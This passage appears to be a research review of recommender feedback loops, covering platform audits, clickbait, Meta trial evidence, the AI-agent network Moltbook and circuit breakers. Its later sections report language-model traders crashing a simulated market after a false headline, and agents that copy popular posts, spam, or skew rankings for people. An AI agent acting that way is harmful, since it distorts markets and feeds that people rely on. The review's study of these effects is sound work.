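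Even in the strongest cases, however, about a third of the feed stayed outside the bots' interests. After the turning point, the next video was about gaming 68% of the time after a gaming video and 67% of the time after an unrelated one. The mix had evidently stabilised, and the ranker was no longer responding much to the latest reaction. The gain in the simple loop was therefore well above 1 at first and then fell, which Kalimeris and colleagues' model predicts and Jiang and colleagues' theorem rules out. A week may be too short to be sure. The audit also tests only the platform's half of the loop, because a bot's taste never grows stronger.

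The bots with two interests reacted to gaming and food in exactly the same way, yet in the later part of their runs 49% of their videos were about gaming and 18% about food. The difference must come from TikTok or from the videos on it. Baumann and colleagues suggest that gaming videos may hold human viewers' attention better, be more numerous, or be easier for software to classify. Each explanation would have different consequences for a harmful niche interest, and the audit cannot show which is correct.

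Bots that got more matching videos also met fewer new hashtags, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.92. Some of this is built into the measure. Gaming videos carry gaming hashtags, which the language model used to identify them, so a feed with more gaming videos will almost inevitably repeat more hashtags. Matching videos also tended to be longer and to have fewer likes than the rest, so a feed that follows someone's interests closely can contain fewer of the shortest and most popular clips.

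### What people on YouTube choose

Bots that blindly follow YouTube's suggestions have often ended up with more partisan, conspiratorial or false videos. But researchers who examined real people's browsing found that viewers mostly reached extreme videos through subscriptions and links on other websites. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call this the amplification paradox and built a small simulation to explain it.

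The recommender suggests what similar users have watched. It offers 600 users a catalogue of 600 items on five topics, ranging from far left to far right. The extreme topics appeal strongly to a few people and hardly at all to everyone else. When simulated users picked at random from twenty suggestions, as a bot might, the suggestions became more extreme. For someone who began with one far-right item, the share of far-right suggestions rose from about 13% to 17% in twenty steps. When users picked according to their tastes, they chose extreme items less often than they would have from the full catalogue. By this comparison, the recommender reduced consumption of extreme content, although it had seemed to promote it when users picked at random.

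The model assumes fixed tastes and was tested with only one set of parameters. The paper describes it as something like an existence proof, which is fair. It shows that both kinds of finding can be true of one recommender, but not that this happened on YouTube.

Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2024) tested YouTube with bots that imitate people. Each bot first watched the history of a real user, so that YouTube would treat it as that user. Some bots then watched what the user had watched next, while others followed the recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than those that copied the user, and the difference was greatest for heavy consumers of partisan material. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside the video stopped reflecting the old preference within about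 30 videos, while the home page changed more slowly. The researchers concluded that viewing mostly reflected individual preference, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

The YouTube and TikTok findings conflict less than they seem to. Both audits found a recommender that adapts quickly to the viewer's behaviour, but the TikTok audit measured how strongly the feed responds to an interest, while the YouTube audit tested whether recommendations push people beyond what they would have chosen. The apps also differ in how much people choose what they watch. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an antitrust case, that people spend more than 70% of their time on TikTok in the For You feed, where the next video plays without the viewer selecting it. On YouTube people more often choose from a list, so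 their own preferences have more chance to correct the ranking.

A real user's history already reflects years of recommendations, so a bot that copies it also carries their influence, much as a chronological feed carries the influence of past rankings. The YouTube experiment can rule out a strong push by the recommender now, but it cannot show where users' preferences came from.

### Novelty and the pace of public attention

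Evidence that novelty attracts attention is older than most of today's feeds. In 2007, Fang Wu and Bernardo Huberman studied Digg, a site where about a million users voted for news stories. They modelled the votes $N_t$ for a story at time $t$ as

$$N_t = (1 + r_t X_t)\,N_{t-1},$$

where $X_t$ is a random positive number and $r_t$ is a novelty factor that shrinks with time. The bracket is a loop gain. Votes attract more votes while a story is fresh, and the gain then falls towards 1. Attention to a typical story halved in a little over an hour. Digg moved older stories down the page as new ones arrived, however, so the decline may reflect lower visibility as well as lost novelty.

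In a 2018 paper in *Science*, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral followed about 126,000 rumour cascades on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, involving some 3 million people. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The false stories also differed more from what users had seen in the previous two months, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. Novelty may therefore explain why false stories spread more, but the researchers could not vary it while keeping everything else about a story the same.

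Twitter's default feed was reverse-chronological for most of those years, and ranking became the default in March 2016. People spread false stories faster than true ones even without an engagement-based ranker. A ranker that learns from shares would presumably favour false stories too, but these data do not measure how much it adds to their spread.

Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2019 that public attention was shifting between topics faster. Hashtags that reached Twitter's top 50 stayed there for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. They found similar acceleration in film ticket sales and in phrases from a century of books, but not in scientific papers or Wikipedia. They attribute the acceleration to people producing and consuming more material, which uses up each topic's share of limited attention sooner.

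Much of that acceleration in the books came before recommender systems existed, which makes it hard to blame them for it. Most of the fall on Twitter also came before its ranked feed. Recommenders may have sped up a process that was already under way, and I would expect them to, since they make it easy to find the next item. But the hashtag data are equally consistent with more people posting about more things.

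Shorter peaks are also weak evidence of less depth. If twice as many topics compete for the top 50, each will stay there for less time even if every reader spends as long as before on each article. Material can be both novel and deep, as a new scientific paper is. To show that novelty displaces depth, researchers would need to follow the same people and measure how long they stay with difficult material as their feeds change.

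### Short videos and sustained attention

*Feeds, Feelings, and Focus*, a 2025 review in *Psychological Bulletin* by Lan Nguyen and colleagues, combined 71 studies with 98,299 participants. People who used more short video tended to do worse on attention. The average correlation was −0.38, a moderate association equivalent to about 14% of the variation in attention between people.

Most of these studies measured viewing and attention at the same time, so the causation could run either way. Someone who finds it hard to concentrate on a film may prefer thirty-second clips. Stress or lack of sleep could also both increase scrolling and weaken attention. When people report their own viewing and distractibility, those who feel guilty about their phone use may exaggerate both.

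The best recent causal evidence concerns phones in general. In a 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus* by Noah Castelo and colleagues, 467 people agreed to block mobile internet on their smartphones for two weeks, but not calls or texts. Their sustained attention improved on a computer test by about as much as it normally declines over ten years of ageing. Random assignment decided who started first, so the result can't be explained by attentive people using their phones less. But the block removed email, news, maps and games along with TikTok, and participants knew they were in an experiment about cutting back.

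In a smaller experiment in 2023, Francesco Chiossi and colleagues tested the effect of format over a few minutes. They interrupted 60 people during a task and gave them TikTok, Twitter, YouTube or nothing during the break. Only the TikTok group became worse at remembering to carry out an intention they had formed before the break. This is an immediate effect on one kind of memory, and it may wear off quickly.

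None of this evidence separates the effects of the ranking from those of the format. A useful comparison would give two groups the same number of short videos for several weeks. An engagement-based ranker would choose the videos for one group, and participants in the other would choose their own in advance. If attention fell equally in both groups, changing the ranking formula would do little to protect it.

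### Clickbait before and after Twitter's ranked feed

In Immorlica and colleagues' model, creators add tricks to increase engagement when a platform ranks content by it. Twitter's switch to engagement-based ranking in 2016 provides a test of this prediction, because it raised the reward for engagement at a known date.

*The effects of algorithmic content selection on user engagement with news* (Dujeancourt and Garz, Jönköping University, 2024) compares German newspapers' tweets with the same papers' Facebook posts, which Twitter's switch to algorithmic content selection did not affect. Likes on the tweets rose by 20% and retweets by 15% within 30 days of the switch. Outlets and topics that were already popular gained most, and sensationalist stories gained more than quality news.

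German news outlets do not seem to have posted more clickbait (headlines that exaggerate or withhold information to get a click) after Twitter switched to ranking posts. Researchers trained software to recognise clickbait and applied it to more than 2 million posts by 37 outlets between January 2013 and June 2017. On Twitter, the average probability that a post was clickbait was 2.8%. This average was rising slowly before Twitter began testing ranking in 2015, fell slightly during the tests and did not rise after the switch.

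The prediction failed here, though the failure is a limited one. Only about 4% of Germans used Twitter for news, so editors had little to gain from rewriting headlines for it. The data end only 15 months after the switch. The outlets were also established newspapers with reputations to protect, and a website founded to attract clicks might have behaved differently.

Facebook, which 25% of Germans used for news, had more clickbait, rising from about 5% in 2013 to about 7% in late 2016. Facebook ranked its feed throughout, so there is no unranked period for comparison. The data do show some feedback from audiences to editors. Outlets published slightly more clickbait in the month after their clickbait had attracted more likes and shares, but doubling the average number of likes and shares would have raised the probability of clickbait by less than 0.1 percentage points.

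Too much clickbait also put readers off. Likes and shares rose with the clickbait probability up to about 21% on Facebook and 6% on Twitter, then fell. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, users' tolerance sets a similar limit and creators go right up to it, but most of these newspapers stayed far below the Facebook limit.

Outlets on Facebook also copied one another. Those with more clickbait than the median reduced it the following month, and those with less increased it. Little changed when Facebook began to penalise clickbait in 2014. A second attempt in 2016 used a classifier based on human-labelled examples, and clickbait then began to decline, although it remained above its early level. A platform can evidently push producers away from clickbait if its classifier is good enough.

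Headlines have become longer, more negative and more click-driven over 20 years, at outlets of every quality, according to the Max Planck Society's *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy*. The study covers headlines from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Times of India* and ABC News Australia, along with some 30 million others. Pietro Nickl, a researcher quoted by idw, calls the change "a process of cultural selection". Editors keep using whatever worked last time, perhaps without noticing. Recommenders could strengthen that selection, but so could any site that counts its own clicks. Cheaper online publishing and a general change in style are other possible causes.

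### What the companies' own records show about rivalry

Court cases and leaks have produced unusually direct evidence of how competitors influence a company's ranking decisions.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Meta added Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021 to keep users from leaving for TikTok. Americans now spend 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. Most of the rest goes to videos from strangers, selected by an algorithm. The court lists causes of this shift besides TikTok, including faster mobile networks, better AI and people's growing reluctance to post in public. TikTok added friend lists and messaging, and told Australian regulators that Reels, YouTube Shorts and its own videos were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable".

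In March 2026 the BBC reported claims by former Meta and TikTok staff, in an article that MyJoyOnline republished. A former Meta engineer said senior managers told his team to allow more "borderline" content, which is harmful but legal, because the company was losing to TikTok and its share price was down. Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, said Instagram launched Reels without sufficient safeguards. An internal paper he supplied found 75% more bullying and harassment and 19% more hate speech in comments on Reels than on the main Instagram feed. Another former employee said the company put 700 staff on Reels while refusing safety teams two child-protection specialists. Ruofan Ding, a former TikTok engineer, said the company changed its algorithm almost every week to gain market share, and that he began to see more borderline posts after users had been browsing for a while.

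Meta replied that "any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong", and pointed to its safety spending and its restricted accounts for teenagers. TikTok called the claims fabricated.

These accounts differ in strength. The engineer's story is one person's recollection of a decision, and the BBC does not name him. The figures on comments come from Meta's own research, but they do not show that Reels' ranking caused the hostility, because Reels may attract different viewers and subjects. The most useful document describes the mechanism. In it, the company notes that people engage heavily with content that outrages them, and that "our algorithms presume that users like that content and want more of it". Kleinberg and colleagues model the same confusion between engagement and preference.

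Borderline content may not always be good for business. In the Facebook experiment that Kalimeris and colleagues describe, showing heavy viewers fewer borderline nude videos slightly increased their other engagement. A manager who relaxes limits on borderline content to catch up with a rival may be assuming a benefit that the company's own tests would not support.

Whether Meta ranks for time spent is also in dispute. *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that lawyers at a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026 showed an internal description of the algorithm as "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement in a maximally principle-less way". Mark Zuckerberg testified that the company had long ago stopped setting teams goals for time spent, and that people spend more time on something when it is valuable. He also said that time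 is one of the few ways to measure progress against competitors. In a 2022 performance review, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, described his main goal as keeping the app culturally relevant, as measured by time and sharing, particularly among teenagers.

Older documents are blunter about engagement than newer ones. The Next Web's *The young ones are the best ones* reports that a 2016 email gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent". Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* describes newer documents with "milestones" in which daily use rises from 40 minutes per person in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg disputed the lawyers' reading of these milestones. Even if they were forecasts rather than targets, a team that fell short of them would probably try to increase use.

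At a trial in Tennessee in August 2026, Tessa Lyons, Instagram's vice president of product, testified that the algorithm is not tuned to maximise time spent, because advertisements lose value and Instagram shows fewer of them as a session goes on (MLex, 2026). Each extra minute may well be worth less, but it could still earn revenue, and a user who opens the app six times a day for five minutes sees fresh advertisements each time. Her testimony is also consistent with a weighted score that gives no weight to time.

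Internal research slides from 2019, included in a selection of exhibits published by the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026), report that teenagers "can't switch off from Instagram even if they want to". All the trial documents warrant caution because lawyers and campaigners chose the most damaging pages from thousands. Some of the material, such as an employee's joke about selling drugs, does not measure addiction. The documents are better evidence of what managers knew and aimed for than of how the ranking affected users.

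### Measuring the effect of one platform on another

The antitrust case also produced the best measurements of how users move between platforms:

| Event | What happened to use of Meta's apps |
|---|---|
| India bans TikTok in 2020 | After nine months, time on Facebook is up more than 60% and on Instagram 150%; in a comparison built from other countries, Facebook is unchanged and Instagram up about 25% |
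| TikTok goes offline in the United States for half a day, January 2025 | Instagram use is 58% or 72% above earlier weekends, depending on the measure, and Facebook use 10% or 12% |

In a randomised experiment with 6,000 people, Meta's expert witness John List paid one group four dollars for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, and they cut their use by about two thirds. Relative to their earlier use of each app, those avoiding Instagram turned most to TikTok, then YouTube. Meta had a strong incentive to look for such results, because it needed to show that it had serious rivals to win the case. But the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the same pattern in all the experiments, including outages that Meta did not arrange.

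These figures measure a different link from the one in the invented example of platforms A and B, where extra attention to a clip on one platform created attention on the other. Here an hour gained by one app is partly an hour lost by another, so the cross-effect is negative. That can be unstable too. If each platform in the example has a gain of 0.6 and a cross-effect of −0.5, subtracting one equation from the other gives

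$$a_{t+1} - b_{t+1} = 1.1\,(a_t - b_t).$$

Total attention settles, but one platform's lead over the other grows by 10% a round. Data from the extra users could widen the lead further. The real apps' gains may be very different from these, and their managers respond to a growing gap by copying the leader, which presumably narrows it.

The records are fairly good evidence that users' time moves between platforms and that companies change their products in response. They offer much less evidence on whether one ranking model changes what another learns. The court found that the same creators often post the same videos to all four big apps, but this does not show whether a clip's success on one app affects its ranking on another.

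A TikTok outage would be a good test of whether one platform's absence changes another's ranking. Researchers could run bots with fixed interests on Instagram in the United States and in a country where TikTok stays online. If TikTok went down only in the United States, its users would bring new behaviour to Instagram, and Instagram's model would train on it. A lasting change in the American bots' feeds, but not in the other country's, would be evidence that the outage had changed Instagram's ranking. Creators moving their videos to Instagram could cause some of the same change, so the researchers would also need to check whether older videos had changed rank. The bots would have to be running before the outage began, because researchers couldn't record the earlier feed afterwards.

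## Observations of social networks used by AI agents

Moltbook is an online forum like Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026. Anyone can download its posts, comments and vote totals, so researchers can study a working network of language-model agents instead of simulating one.

The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps a language model working on its owner's computer. Owners describe the agent's character and tasks in a few text files, and some add a memory file. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), once the owner has installed Moltbook's instructions, the agent downloads a checklist from the site's server at regular intervals (every 30 minutes since 5 February) and follows it. It reads the feed, may comment on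 a post or write one, and then waits for the next check.

Each post belongs to a topic-based forum called a submolt. Other agents vote it up or down, and the feed can rank posts by the resulting score. An agent's karma is a running total of the approval it has received.

Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026) reports that Meta did not disclose the price and that the two founders will join its AI research division as part of the deal.

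Moltbook is much less active than at its launch. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments up to 6 October 2026. Weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90%. By October the site still had about 10,000 new posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents.

### Who is behind the accounts

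The number of registered agents is a poor guide to the number of participants. Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million agents within weeks of opening, but only about 185,000 posted or commented in the first eight months. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts, an average of about 88 each.

Zerhoudi and colleagues infer the opposite, that there are no bot farms, because nearly all of the 106,916 X accounts they found linked to agents were linked to exactly one agent. But one person can open many X accounts. The typical linked account had no followers, and 71% had a default picture and no biography, as one would expect of accounts opened only to register an agent.

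People may also have written some of the posts. Owners can tell an agent what to say, and in February a *Wired* reporter posted directly by copying the commands that agents use. Moltbook then introduced a puzzle to keep humans out, but a person can pass it by giving it to an AI. De Marzo and colleagues argue that there is too much activity for people to plausibly control each interaction. This argument is convincing for the average post but less so for the few that attract most of the attention, because people could easily have written those.

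### How agents distribute attention

In the first twelve days, attention was distributed far more unequally than activity. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.601 for posts per account and 0.992 for upvotes. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of all upvotes.

Those vote counts are doubtful. One post had 886,840 upvotes when only 15,083 accounts had posted or commented. In the data that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected up to 9 March, no post has more than 7,858 upvotes. Automated voting or a software fault probably produced the largest early counts, and Moltbook seems to have removed them later. Without the top 1% of accounts, upvotes are still distributed very unequally, with a coefficient of 0.786.

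The first quarter of agents to post received an average of 1,692 upvotes each (median 21), and the last quarter received an average of 1.9 (median 1). Price and colleagues do not claim that early popularity caused later popularity, because early agents had more days to collect votes and fewer competitors, and their owners may have been more skilled.

Comments on Moltbook are less concentrated than on Reddit, at least in the longest discussions. In the curves De Marzo and colleagues fitted, a discussion ten times as long is about 17 times as rare on Moltbook and five to eight times as rare on Reddit. They first excluded the 0.8% of posts that spam bots had flooded. Those posts held about half of all the comments collected, so the resemblance to a human network depends on leaving out much of what the agents wrote.

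New comments become less frequent as a post ages, much as they do on Twitter. The proportional growth rate of a ten-hour-old discussion is about one seventeenth that of a one-hour-old discussion. Language models presumably don't lose interest in older posts, so the more likely cause is that newer posts push older ones out of view. This adds to the suspicion that lower visibility also explains part of the decline on Digg that Wu and Huberman attributed to lost novelty.

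Upvotes increase more slowly with comments on Moltbook than on Reddit. Moltbook posts with ten times as many comments have only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that the agents' checklist included commenting but not voting. However, a general reluctance to vote wouldn't explain the difference, because it would reduce every post's upvotes by the same proportion and leave the ratio at ten. De Marzo and colleagues tested four other explanations, including downvotes and the author's standing, and rejected them all.

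### Quick replies and little conversation

Most discussions on Moltbook end after one round of replies. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of threads no comment received a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. Threads with at least 25 comments go a little deeper. De Marzo and colleagues found that these threads had a median depth of three levels, and that further comments made them wider but not deeper.

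The first comment typically arrived within 55 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues consider this too fast for reading and composing a reply, but a language model can do both in seconds. If 15,000 agents each check the site every half hour, about eight check it every second, so a quick first reply is unsurprising.

The content of the replies is better evidence that they are shallow. Software trained on human debates found no argumentative connection between comment and post in 64.6% of cases. Some of those comments, such as jokes or thanks, may still be relevant. Comments also shared only about 3% of their vocabulary with the post, although this measure is low for any short reply to a long text.

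The ranking is only partly responsible for this. Agents visit the feed at fixed intervals set by the checklist, and many keep no memory between visits, so they have little reason to return to a conversation. Longer posts seem to attract more responses. Posts of more than 500 words got some engagement 85% of the time, compared with 17% for posts of ten words or fewer, although many of the shortest posts were probably automated spam.

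### After an agent's most popular post

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month to see whether votes changed their behaviour. For each agent, they found the post with the most upvotes and calculated what share of the agent's posts came after it. The share was about 60% for agents with the most karma and about 35% for those with little. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents post more after a reward.

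The comparison is weaker than it looks. Suppose votes had no effect, and an agent's most popular post was equally likely to be any of its posts. On average, an agent with three posts would then write a third of them after the most popular one, and an agent with a hundred would write almost half. If agents with little karma post less, this alone could produce a decline like the one in the data. The 60% for agents with the most karma is higher than chance would give, but upvotes were easier to get in the site's first days, so an agent's most popular post would tend to be an early one even if the agent ignored votes.

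Agents' posts also became less similar to their personas, the short self-descriptions on their profiles, after their most popular post. Among 9,214 agents, average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and it fell for 71% of agents. There was no control group of similar agents without a popular post. Similarity also fell during agents' first week on the site, whether or not they had received votes.

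Spam may have contributed too. Formulaic messages that "mint" a digital token made up 57% of all posts in the dataset, and most of these appeared on 9 February. If the calculation includes them, an agent that wrote a popular post in January and minted tokens in February would appear to have abandoned its persona in response to a reward.

Hostile comments clustered within threads but rarely led to quarrels. When a post attacked another agent, 13.7% of the comments under it were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. After a hostile first comment, 25.9% of later comments were hostile, compared with 11.1% otherwise. Most hostile comments got no reply, and the replies they did get were mostly neutral. These figures do not prove that one agent's hostility caused another's, because some subjects may provoke hostility from everyone who comments.

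### Engagement feedback without retraining

El and Zou changed a model's behaviour by training it on what an audience preferred. On Moltbook, votes can change an agent's behaviour without further training by changing what it reads. When the feed ranks posts by votes, an agent reads popular posts just before it writes. If it imitates them and other agents vote for the imitation, the next agent sees more posts like them. An owner who wants more karma can also rewrite the agent's instructions.

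Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of posts are confessions about being an AI, and votes make each of them 1.2 times as likely to appear in the feed as any other post. If agents write confessions in proportion to how many they see, confessions rise to 41% of posts after ten rounds and 81% after twenty. Engagement optimisation could produce this result without retraining a model.

De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied AI agents that edited a small public wiki in June 2026 and found that they copied one another's choice of pages. An agent's chance of choosing a page was roughly proportional to the page's share of the list of recent edits. Each edit put its page back at the top of the list, where more agents would see it. A simulation with this rule reproduced how unevenly the agents were spread across pages,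 although the simulated agents had no preference for any page. The list showed the newest edits first, so attention can concentrate in this way without a ranking by popularity.

It is less clear that votes on Moltbook push content in any particular direction. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, upvotes were almost unrelated to a post's length (a correlation of 0.06) and more closely related to its number of comments (0.32). Votes may mostly go to posts that were already visible, in which case the feedback amplifies early luck more than it favours any type of content.

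Moltbook's operators can also change the agents' behaviour by editing the checklist. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, agents ignored general advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became an explicit step in it. Moltbook also banned cryptocurrency promotion from its largest forum on 14 February, but the effect of the ban is uncertain. Such posts then fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but their share of the forum fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. This implies that all other posts fell by about 79%, so most of the decline had some other cause.

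### Recommending forums to agents

If agents mostly follow what is visible, a recommender that tries to learn each agent's tastes may have little to learn. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, tested this on ten weeks of activity by 175,000 agents. After removing agents with fewer than five posts or comments, they trained nine recommendation methods on the first nine weeks. Each method then had to predict which new forums an agent would join in the tenth. The table shows the average share of an agent's new forums that appeared in the method's top ten:

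| Method | Basis of the recommendation | Forums found |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | The same popular forums for everyone | 2.3% |
| Item similarity | Forums that share members with the agent's own | 2.4% |
| LightGCN | Learned profiles of agents and forums | 2.4% |
| SASRec | The order of the agent's past activity | 2.3% |
| BPR-MF | Learned profiles of agents and forums | 1.5% |
| User similarity | Forums used by similar agents | 1.5% |
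| HybridMF | Learned profiles and the content of posts | 1.3% |
| Content similarity | The content of the agent's own posts | 0.6% |
| Random | None | Close to 0% |

The first four methods are statistically tied, and item similarity did significantly better than each of the other four non-random methods. More data did not help BPR-MF. Among agents with at least 100 recorded actions, BPR-MF found 0.24% of the new forums, compared with 0.84% for item similarity. An agent's description of itself was almost useless for predicting which new forums it would go to.

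Item similarity, LightGCN and SASRec all use the agent's own history, and LightGCN also learns a profile for each agent, but none of them did detectably better than showing every agent the same popular forums. Li, Han and Zhang interpret this as evidence that agents have weaker preferences than people, which is a stronger conclusion than the table supports.

The test also left out the forums that an agent already used. In Feng and colleagues' data, 86% of agents took part in only one submolt, so a recommender that predicted they would stay there would often have been right. A random list of 50 forums from more than 5,000 should find about 0.9% of an agent's new forums, but here it found 0.02%. Accuracy may have been low for every method because most of the agents joined no new forum that week and were counted as failures.

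Moltbook's public data don't record impressions, so when an agent doesn't comment on a post, researchers can't tell whether it ignored the post or was never shown it. Popular forums may do well in the test because the feed shows them most often, or because Moltbook's instructions use the largest forum in their examples. Weighting forums by karma raised the popularity method's score from 2.3% to 5.3%, so votes help somewhat in predicting where agents go next, even if they are a poor guide to quality.

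The test covers only Moltbook's first ten weeks, when most of its agents were new. De Marzo and colleagues found that some early patterns, such as the exact distribution of comments, did not last. Agents with better memory might also develop steadier preferences.

### When people and agents share a feed

On a mainstream platform, a recommender may learn from people and agents together without knowing which is which. Li, Han and Zhang warn that this could weaken personalisation for people, though they did not test a mixed population. An invented example shows how. Suppose people in some group click on 20% of the gardening posts they see and 10% of the celebrity posts. Agents in the same group click on 5% of gardening posts and 30% of celebrity posts, which are more popular overall. The recommender sees only the average:

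| Share of views by agents | Gardening clicks | Celebrity clicks | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 10% | Gardening |
| 10% | 18.5% | 12% | Gardening |
| 30% | 15.5% | 16% | Celebrity |

The order changes when agents account for about 29% of views. A few accounts could reach that share, because software can act much faster than people. If one account in a hundred is an agent and views 50 times as many posts as each person, agents account for about a third of views. On Moltbook, the most active agent still running at the end of Zerhoudi and colleagues' study had performed 58,995 actions, typically a hundredth of a second apart.

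A ranker that uses detailed histories might learn to treat people and agents differently. Agents' activity is more likely to distort recommendations for new users, about whom the ranker has little data, and recommendations based on popularity counts that all users share. Agents' activity in old data could also mislead engineers who use that data to test a new ranker. If personalisation helps people but not agents, an average over both will underestimate its value to people.

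Outsiders can count AI-made posts in mainstream feeds more easily than they can count AI readers. For its *AI Slop Report* of November 2025, the video-software company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and judged 104 of the first 500 short videos in its feed (21%) to be AI-generated. This figure comes from one account with no viewing history, so it may not apply to people who have used YouTube for years. It also measures what the ranker shows, whereas the mixing problem depends on who watches and clicks.

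Li, Han and Zhang suggest that platforms detect agents and leave their data out of training and testing. That makes sense for spam bots, but a user agent's choices can contain information about a person. If an assistant buys a quiet toaster because its owner asked for one, a shop that discards the purchase loses evidence of what the owner wanted. The shop could instead label such purchases and learn from them separately, if agents identify themselves.

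## Technical limits on amplification

Engineers can limit a feedback loop by slowing the spread of an item, changing what the ranker maximises, changing the data it is trained on, or restricting the software agents that act on its output. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from simulations or from tests on one platform at a time.

### The flash crash

The idea of a circuit breaker comes from stock markets. US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of 1987, but people who worry about interacting algorithms usually cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to a report by the US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

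High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. At one point the firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but ended up holding only about 200 more. Volume was a poor proxy for demand, as engagement can be for what people value.

The exchange's software then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover. The pause may have caused the recovery, since five seconds is a long time for trading software, but one event can't prove it. Exchanges later added pauses for individual shares. Under the current rule, the price of a large company's shares cannot move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

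*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested this rule in a simulated market with hundreds of AI traders. Each trader followed decisions measured from one of three language models, which usually sold everything they held after a false headline about an investigation into the company. With 400 traders, the headline crashed the price in every run, by about 9.6% on average. The rule never paused trading in 300 runs with 200 or 400 traders. The orders arrived over four minutes, so the average that sets the limit fell along with the price.

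A faster rule, which froze the AI traders' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall, reduced the average drop to 1.1%. A circuit breaker for posts could have the same weakness as the exchange rule. If it compares a post's spread with that post's recent average, steady growth raises the average too, and the breaker may never trip.

One safeguard, selling automatically after a 3% loss, made the simulated crashes much worse. With this rule, 400 of 450 shocks wiped out more than half the share price, because each wave of sales triggered the next. Barring traders from trading after the same loss avoided this. A safeguard can increase the loop gain if its response feeds back into the quantity it measures.

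### Pausing posts that spread quickly

On social media, a circuit breaker would stop a platform from recommending a post once its sharing passed a threshold, at least until someone had reviewed it. Followers of the people who shared it might still see it.

Suppose each share puts a post in front of 40 followers and 20 strangers, and 2% of viewers share it again. The branching ratio is 60 × 0.02 = 1.2, so each generation of shares is 20% larger than the last. If the platform stops showing the post to strangers, the ratio falls to 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 and the cascade dies out. How large it gets first depends on when the breaker trips. Starting from 100 original shares:

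| Generations before the breaker trips | Shares so far | Expected shares still to come | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| 5 | 993 | 995 | 1,988 |
| 10 | 3,215 | 2,477 | 5,692 |
| 15 | 8,744 | 6,163 | 14,907 |

After the first few generations, waiting five more generations roughly triples the total. A complete pause sets the ratio to zero only while it lasts. If people are just as keen to share the post afterwards, the cascade restarts where it stopped, so a pause helps only if interest fades in the meantime or the review leads to further action.

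A breaker on one platform can also reduce attention on another. In the earlier example of linked platforms A and B, attention grew by 10% a round. If a breaker lowers A's own gain from 0.6 to 0.3, combined attention shrinks by about 3% a round. This assumes that the pause on A doesn't lead people to look for the post on B, which would raise the cross-effect. Nobody appears to have tested a breaker on two live platforms at once.

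The main objection to limiting amplification is that platforms may demote posts they should not have. In October 2020 Facebook reduced the reach of a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop while it waited for fact-checkers. Mark Zuckerberg wrote to Congress in 2024 that the company should not have demoted the story and no longer demoted posts in the United States while waiting for a fact-check.

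An age limit, like X's 48-hour cut-off, is cruder but needs no judgement about content. A simulation in *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues, 2026) suggests why it might help. When everyone could see every post, ranking by past engagement showed people almost nothing but the earliest posts, which were good in some runs and bad in others. The average quality of what people saw was 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.38 when the newest posts came first. An age limit would remove those early posts, though the simulation didn't test one.

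Ranking by engagement slightly improved quality on networks built from friends or followed accounts. Saeed and colleagues conclude that a platform's structure matters more than its algorithm. Their finding that ranking made no difference on a Reddit-like site is weak evidence for this, because only 0.8% of posts there reached anyone under either ranking.

### Limits on forwarding and resharing

WhatsApp's messages are encrypted, so the company can't judge their content, but it can limit how people pass them on. By 2019 it had cut the number of chats a user could forward a message to at once from 256 to 20, and then to 5.

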